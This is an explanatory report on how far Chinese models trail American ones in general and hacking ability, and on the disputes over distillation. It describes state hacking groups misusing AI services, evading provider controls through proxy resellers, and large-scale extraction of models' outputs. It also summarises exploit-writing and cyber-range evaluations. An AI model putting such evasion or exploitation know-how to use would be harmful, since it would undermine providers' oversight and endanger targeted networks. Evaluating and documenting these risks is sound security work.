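# Chinese and North Korean AI Capability Compared with Western Labs: Independent Training, Distillation and the Timing of Cyber Risk

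## The actors and the ways to obtain an AI model

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write, reason, produce software and operate a computer. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies build many of the closest rivals. Since early 2025, American firms and officials have argued that the Chinese developers owe much of their progress to *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese government rejects the charge, and some independent researchers find the evidence weak. Whether the charge is true matters for security as well as trade, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help to defend a network or break into one. Governments therefore want to know when the Chinese and North Korean states will have models as good at this as the best American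 ones.

The dispute began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to reason about as well as the American company OpenAI's o1, at a fraction of the usual cost. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay that argues for sanctions. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, all reported organised attempts to extract their models' abilities. In June Anthropic accused the Chinese group Alibaba of doing this, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In July the White House accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Beijing accused American firms of the same practice that month, according to Deccan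 Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). American security agencies issued a joint warning in September.

### Companies, armed forces and hacking groups

Discussions of what "China" or "North Korea" can do with AI group together organisations with different aims, budgets and access to technology. The accusations of distillation concern commercial companies. In their September warning, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, an online-shopping and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. The agencies listed Claude, OpenAI's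 ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as the targets.

The agencies also thought it likely that the Chinese government was aware of this, which does not mean that the government directed it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. The government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not instruct companies to distil American models.

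The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, appears in the evidence mainly as a customer. According to Just Security, the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, has documented dozens of PLA contracts for systems that use DeepSeek models. The contractors who fill these orders can adapt a published model instead of training one from scratch. But the companies that develop the models are not clearly separate from the military. American officials say that DeepSeek has willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence work, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist for helping to modernise the military.

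State hacking groups break into networks on behalf of an intelligence service or a military command. Outsiders know them mostly by labels from security companies, such as APT31 and APT41 for two Chinese groups (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat") and Kimsuky and UNC2970 for two North Korean ones. In August 2026 a government advisory, which circulated among hospitals as the American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), warned of another China-linked group, labelled QTFY, that attacks military and critical infrastructure.

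North Korea has no company comparable to DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Star's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024) reports that the country founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and that some of its researchers have worked with scholars in China. The most important organisation for hacking is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency that includes Kimsuky. Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* reports that Kim Jong Un has ordered the bureau to set up a "Research Center 227" for AI-powered hacking.

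### How developers build and release a model

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, and picks up grammar, facts and much general competence along the way. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but little training in using it to do what a user wants.

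*Post-training* teaches the base model to follow instructions, reason through long problems and use tools. Developers show it selected examples of good answers, or let it attempt problems and reward it when it succeeds. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including both stages and related expenses. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. That shift matters for the present dispute because another model's answers are easiest to use in post-training, where they can replace examples that people would otherwise have to write.

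Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's *weights* or parameters. If the developer publishes the file, the model is *open-weight*, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it without an internet connection and train it further. The developer usually still keeps the training data and training code private. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file on its own or a partner's machines and sells access through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. The leading American models are closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published weights.

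### Five ways to hold an AI capability

An organisation that wants an AI capability can train a model, distil one, download one, use someone else's as a service, or steal the weights. These routes differ in what they require and in how easily outsiders can take the capability away.

| Route | Chips | Skill | Access | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Tens of thousands or more for a leading model | Very high | Large bodies of data | On chip suppliers, for the next model |
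| Distil a model | Far fewer, if a base model already exists | High | The teacher's outputs, in quantity | On the teacher's provider, for further gains |
| Download open weights | Enough to run the model | Modest | An internet connection, once | On the publisher, for newer versions only |
| Use a service | None | Low | An account, or a reseller's | On the provider, every day |
| Steal the weights | Enough to run a very large model | High, in both intrusion and engineering | A company's internal systems, or an insider | None for the stolen copy, which gets no updates |

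Even a company that trains its own models may depend on foreign suppliers for chips. Just Security reports that Chinese firms have obtained American chips despite export controls through stockpiles, smuggling, front companies and data centres in third countries, among other means. North Korea is more constrained. Sanctions have held back its own AI infrastructure, though it could rent computing power from cloud providers, according to a report by the think tank 38 North, summarised in hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*.

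Distillation gives a developer its own model, which keeps working after the teacher model's provider closes the developer's account. But further gains of the same kind require a better teacher and renewed access to it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in April 2026 that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. He had an interest in saying so, but researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had similarly warned their own colleagues in 2024 that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

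Downloading is the obvious way for a hacking group to obtain an AI model. When the group runs the model locally, no company sees its requests. The publisher cannot recall the model, and its safeguards against misuse are easier to remove than those of a closed model. Genians, a South Korean security company, examined the logs of servers that Kimsuky used and found three programs for running downloaded models locally. It found no sign that the group had trained a model, such as large training datasets or the model files that training leaves behind.

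An AI service gives actors access to stronger models, but the provider can monitor how they use them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how APT31, APT41 and UNC2970 used Gemini in late 2025 for tasks such as analysing vulnerabilities, fixing code and researching targets. Google closed the accounts it found and used what it learned to make Gemini refuse more such requests. Providers can also restrict access to their strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that suspected state-sponsored groups were among those who used Claude for hacking, but that the company found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Actors can get around these controls. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but a grey market of proxy resellers, which the September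 advisory calls "transfer stations", sells access to American models there.

Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once, but there is little public evidence of such theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state groups it tracks. That is one company's view of a single year, and the victim of a successful theft might not notice it. The closest case dates from 2024, when American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such secrets can help a rival train a model, but they do not amount to a finished one.

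### Reverse-engineering, copying and training

People sometimes say that Chinese companies have "reverse-engineered" American models. In ordinary software, reverse engineering means working back from a finished program to its design or source code. In this debate, it nearly always means distillation, in which a developer sends requests to one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) on the replies. The developer never sees the teacher's weights or the code that produced them.

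Press accounts blur the difference between breaking into a network to take a model and distilling one. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract models in its account of the same April memo, although Kratsios was condemning distillation. The September advisory describes requests that go through normal APIs, cloud providers and resellers while hiding who sent them. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that rivals who wanted high-tech secrets used to have to break into a company, whereas a customer of an AI service can try to "clone" selected abilities from outside. Kratsios also wrote that the resulting models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals.

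A Chinese company's model can be partly trained independently and partly copied from another model. In a small example from the Reuters review, Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers in November 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba had already pre-trained that model at its own expense and on its own data. A few thousand answers could improve the model's reasoning only because it had already learned the language, mathematics and general knowledge that the answers relied on. Commercial models can combine the two methods in the same way on a far larger scale.

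This also partly defuses the dispute over Kimi K3, the Moonshot model at the centre of the July accusation. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported the American claim that the model incorporated outputs from Claude Fable 5. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The lack of evidence is a real objection, but the innovations alone do not rebut the claim, because a company can design a new kind of model, pre-train it on its own chips and still train it on American models' outputs afterwards. The September advisory goes further than the July claim and describes distillation as the core of the named companies' development rather than a supplement, according to the summary in WaterISAC's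 *Joint Advisory* (2026). Even if that is right, somebody had to supply a capable base model and the computing power to train it further. Distillation also requires a teacher model that already exists, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

### Four questions in one dispute

Much of the public argument becomes easier to follow once it is in four parts:

1. How far do the best Chinese models trail the best American ones?
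2. Did Chinese companies distil American models?
3. How much did distillation contribute to what the Chinese models can do?
4. Who can use the resulting models for attacks?

Each calls for different evidence. A benchmark score can measure the lag, but two models with the same score may have been developed in very different ways. A provider's account records can show that someone collected millions of answers, but not how much those answers helped. Just Security, while arguing for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a given campaign and that the gain probably varies with the skill of the company using the data.

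The parties often answer a different question from the one their opponents asked. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They disagreed about how much distillation contributed, but neither side denied that it takes place. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and, in the same statement, defended distillation as a common and neutral technique. The ministry would need the second defence only if the companies had done what they were accused of. Distillation in general is not illegal, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation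 attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that American companies routinely apply to their own models. The complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the terms of use and the regional restrictions. Such a breach matters a great deal for sanctions but has almost no bearing on what a model can do, so the legal argument doesn't settle any of the four questions.

A model's origin matters least for the question about attacks. A Qwen model on a Kimsuky server works the same whether Alibaba trained it on its own data or on the outputs of American models. A Chinese or North Korean group with a Gemini or Claude account is already using an American model, so it is limited by how much the provider lets it do before closing the account, not by the capability gap between Chinese and American companies.

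## How far Chinese models trail American ones overall

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models five weeks to ten months behind the best American ones. Some of that range reflects real changes in the gap, since developers in both countries released new models every few weeks during 2026. Most of it comes from differences in the tests used and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

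### From test results to months

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newly released open-weight model. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

CAISI's method adapts item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring examinations. Examiners cannot rank pupils who sat different papers by their marks alone, because one paper may have been harder. They therefore estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI does the same with AI models in place of pupils and benchmark tasks in place of questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

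p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. It reports ability on a scale where a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of success and a 400-point increase multiplies them by ten.

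On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

To convert these differences in ability into time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how many months earlier the American line reached a Chinese model's score. V4 Pro scores at roughly the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro.

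If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points between that model's release and GPT-5.5's in April 2026, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks, far less than the choice of tests does.

### Public and held-out tests

V4 Pro's results varied widely across benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were *held-out*, meaning their questions are not public, so developers cannot have trained a model on them.

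| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No, though some outsiders may have seen it | 46% | 63% | 79% |

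On science and mathematics tests alone, V4 Pro would seem level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. One reason is that these tests have become too easy to separate strong models, which all score above 90%. That does not explain the software results. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, where there was still room for improvement, but by 34 on PortBench. The gap was probably smaller on SWE-Bench Verified because developers tune their models to well-known public tests. Some people also read weak scores on held-out tests as a sign of copying, but ordinary tuning would produce the same pattern.

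*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of eight private and nine public benchmarks, found a similar split. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the closed frontier on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. This difference largely explains why CAISI disagrees with DeepSeek, which put its own model three to six months behind. DeepSeek's estimate is larger than the gap on the benchmarks it chose to report, where, according to CAISI, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

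Tests also go out of date, so a company can close the gap on one generation of tests just as its rivals move on to abilities that those tests hardly measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis compares models within successive eras, scoring each against the best result of its time. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. In the same month, OpenAI released the full version of o1, a reasoning model, which DeepSeek did not yet have on the market.

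### Chinese models and open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model resembles CAISI's, but it works with whole benchmarks and also estimates how sharply each one separates stronger models from weaker ones. In data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and a Chinese model first beat in May 2024.

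A later Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This is shorter than the older figure for Chinese models, but the difference is not good evidence of rapid Chinese progress because the two calculations use different rules. For the Chinese lag, Epoch treats models as equal if their scores are within one point. For the open-weight lag, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and refits the index, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the samples, a rule that favors the open model. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months, close to the Chinese average.

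Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so people often use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between Chinese and American ones. But in 2024 some of the best open-weight models were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it was released that July, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), an analysis by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. Averages for open-weight models that reach back that far therefore make the Chinese lag look too short. When a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, a comparison of open-weight models leaves it out and can make the lag look too long.

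### Votes on Arena

The smallest and most quoted estimate of the gap comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index. It found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464.

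The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by the lower score. It means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. Converting the points into votes is more informative. On Arena's scale, too, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a 39-point lead means that users would prefer Opus 4.6's answer about 56% of the time.

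That is a narrow lead, but it measures voters' preferences. Voters can judge an answer's tone and layout and whether it seems right, but most will not check a long proof or test a large program. When both models answer an everyday question well, the vote is nearly random, even if one model is much better at hard tasks. The Arena result is therefore compatible with a lag of several months on hard problems. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were gaps in benchmark scores, which are a different measure.

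### Months against points

A lag in months is roughly the gap in index points divided by the number of points the frontier gains each month, so the same gap means a longer lag when the frontier advances more slowly. Epoch's average open-weight gap in early 2026 was 8 points, which is a lag of 4 months if the frontier gains 2 points a month, or 6.4 months if it gains 1.25.

Both speeds are realistic. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post on the July 2026 models, fitted trends to individual companies' scores on Epoch's index. Anthropic was gaining about 25 points a year, or 2.1 a month, and OpenAI about 14 a year, or 1.2 a month.

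Chinese models' lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. Suppose the gap widens from 8 points to 10 while the frontier's rate of improvement rises from 1.25 points a month to 2.5. The lag then falls from 6.4 months to 4. The blogger thezvi made this point about Moonshot's July model in *On Kimi K3*, writing that it was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now".

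The gap is more concrete when measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, used data from METR, an organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and found that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. If the doubling took four months, as scaling01 estimates for software work, the same lag would mean tasks more than twice as long.

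Whether China appears to be falling further behind also depends partly on the scale used. CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, shows a roughly constant gap. That index runs from 0 to 100, whereas CAISI's has no upper limit. On a test with a maximum of 100%, going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, but going from 80% to 90% multiplies them by 2.25. A constant gap in points can therefore hide a growing gap in ability as scores approach the maximum. The indexes also contain different tests, so the scale is probably only part of the explanation.

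### Objections to CAISI's figures

The Decoder also said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of a government that restricts chip exports to China and accuses Chinese companies of stealing American technology, and a large lag suggests that American policy is working. PortBench, one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst, belongs to CAISI, which has not published it, so outsiders can't check the questions or the grading. Held-out tests are kept private because published ones would soon turn up in training data.

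CAISI can answer some of these criticisms. It fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. It reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to show that it had installed V4 Pro properly. It also published results that favour DeepSeek, showing that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price.

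These answers address the cruder suspicions, but they don't show that the chosen tests are representative. A correct score on multiple-choice science questions is also only weak evidence that the setup suited the model on long programming tasks. CAISI ran every model with the same agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A model trained with different software might do worse for that reason alone.

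People with no stake in American policy get results similar to CAISI's, which is the better defence of its estimate. V4 Pro also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles written by the ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation. Epoch estimates a lag of seven months, and the lag on private benchmarks is 8 to 10 months, both close to CAISI's eight. Political bias could have shifted CAISI's figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to have created the lag.

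### Models that the public cannot use

Most of these comparisons date a model from its public release, although companies have their best models earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and offered it to selected organisations. The public had no comparable model until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Scaling01 estimates that the two models score 161 and 160 points on Epoch's index. Counting from February instead of June would add about three and a half months to any lag measured at that level.

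Epoch gives unreleased American models as one reason its estimate of the gap may be too low. Scaling01 suggests that longer safety testing in the United States hides perhaps another month of the gap. Chinese companies must have unreleased models too, but much less is publicly known about them. American companies probably have more, since a company that is trying to catch up has good reason to release a strong model quickly. This is a guess based on incentives, and no one has measured the difference.

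The lag is usually defined as the time since American models were at the level Chinese models have now reached. A further limitation of this measure is that it does not change when an American company makes a large leap. Mythos Preview had no effect on the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, because K3 was nowhere near its level. scaling01 put K3's lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. The same post projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The longer figure is the relevant one for planning against future threats, because it estimates when China will have what the United States has today, but it is a forecast and so less certain.

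### The position in December 2026

CAISI's own results show no clear trend in the lag. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, and found it weaker at practical software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released almost six months earlier. The following April, DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

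Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to break the pattern in July. It came first in Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages and other things users see) and placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

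The evidence for parity was selective. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and that none tested serious mathematics or very long texts. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, so there is no government estimate of K3's overall lag.

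Scaling01 calculated that K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where it ranked third, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, based on preliminary scores for the latter. More than half the weight of the Intelligence Index comes from agent work and short programming tasks, which are among K3's strengths. Epoch's index also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Thezvi estimated the overall lag at no less than four months and most likely six. K3 was probably almost level with American models in everyday programming but half a year behind in general ability.

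In late October Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more computing power (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). The American companies soon released stronger models, and by early December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

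Raschka's comparison uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release.

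Three months is probably an underestimate. K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out, about two months less than on Epoch's index. If K3.1 Pro's lag is also two months longer on Epoch's index, it was about four months behind at release and five in early December. Raschka's figure also excludes closed Chinese models. Alibaba launched the closed model Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A company's claim at launch is weak evidence, as the results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 showed.

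Forecasts of the lag have done badly. In *Prediction*, a blog post for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin extended the trends on the Intelligence Index and predicted that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, had warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months. Forecasts also depend heavily on the index used. In Scaling01's trends, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never do on Epoch's.

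Chinese models lead in one broad category, open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. When compared with all American models, Chinese models have led on only one broad measure, Arena's ranking by user votes. The two countries have traded first place there several times since early 2025, according to The Next Web. No Chinese model has come first in CAISI's overall results, and none had led Epoch's index by the end of 2025. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index in July 2026 was more than four points below Fable 5's.

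## How far Chinese models trail in hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, estimates that the best Chinese models do about as well on hacking tests as the best American models did four to seven months earlier. This is close to their lag in general ability. Individual results look less consistent. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, had matched an American model from June at breaking into simulated company networks.

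### Exploit-writing tests and cyber ranges

An *exploit* is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner does not want. In an exploit-writing benchmark, the model receives a known flaw and tries to build an exploit for it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. These flaws are hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of them.

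The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the published fix. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley score 16 capabilities, which they group into levels from reaching the faulty code to *arbitrary code execution*, where an attacker can run any code they like on the target. The *sandbox*, a barrier that Google built to contain the damage from such flaws, lies between the two. Grading software checks each capability by running the model's code, so a model gains nothing by merely claiming success. The software tests the more advanced capabilities against random values that the model cannot know in advance.

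Lee and Brumley published results for nine models in May 2026. The table covers five of them. It shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each level in at least one of three attempts.

| Level | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
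| Gains limited control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Gains control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Achieves arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the restricted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved code execution. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw, when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. The other models stalled with widely varying amounts of their budget left, so a lack of turns alone does not explain their failures.

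This kind of test covers one part of an attack. The model does not have to discover the flaw, choose a victim, move through a network or avoid being noticed. V8 is also better protected than most software, so a model that fails on it may still be able to exploit weaker programs.

A *cyber range* covers more of an attack. It is a simulated computer network that the model must work through alone. One AISI range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

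AISI deliberately left a route through this network. Nobody defends it during the test, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A good result therefore does not show that a model could avoid detection or continue its attack once a security team responded.

The ranges also leave out human operators, which can make a model look less useful to an attacker than it is. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. A person could probably correct the second problem more easily. As a crude substitute for a human operator, Lee and Brumley used automatic prompts that urged a model to continue or submit what it had. With these prompts, Kimi K2.6 gained limited control on three flaws instead of none and GPT-5.5 on 22 instead of 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

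### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. It used 70 short hacking exercises, some within reach of a technically minded novice and others meant for specialists with more than ten years' experience. On these exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

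The "4 to 7 months" is therefore two results from two kinds of test, not a margin of error. AISI gives less weight to the longer lag because it comes from the ranges, and AISI has far fewer ranges than exercises. Both figures are for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. V4 Pro was five months behind on the exercises, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

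AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's results from late 2025 are consistent with that range. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications, while Claude Opus 4 solved 66.7%. On Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. Opus 4 scored higher on both tests despite being almost six months older, so the Chinese model's lag was longer than the age gap between them.

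The gap has probably narrowed since 2025, but AISI's July figures do not establish whether it will stay narrow. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched all dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar advances. But AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had not tuned its setup to them.

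### Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

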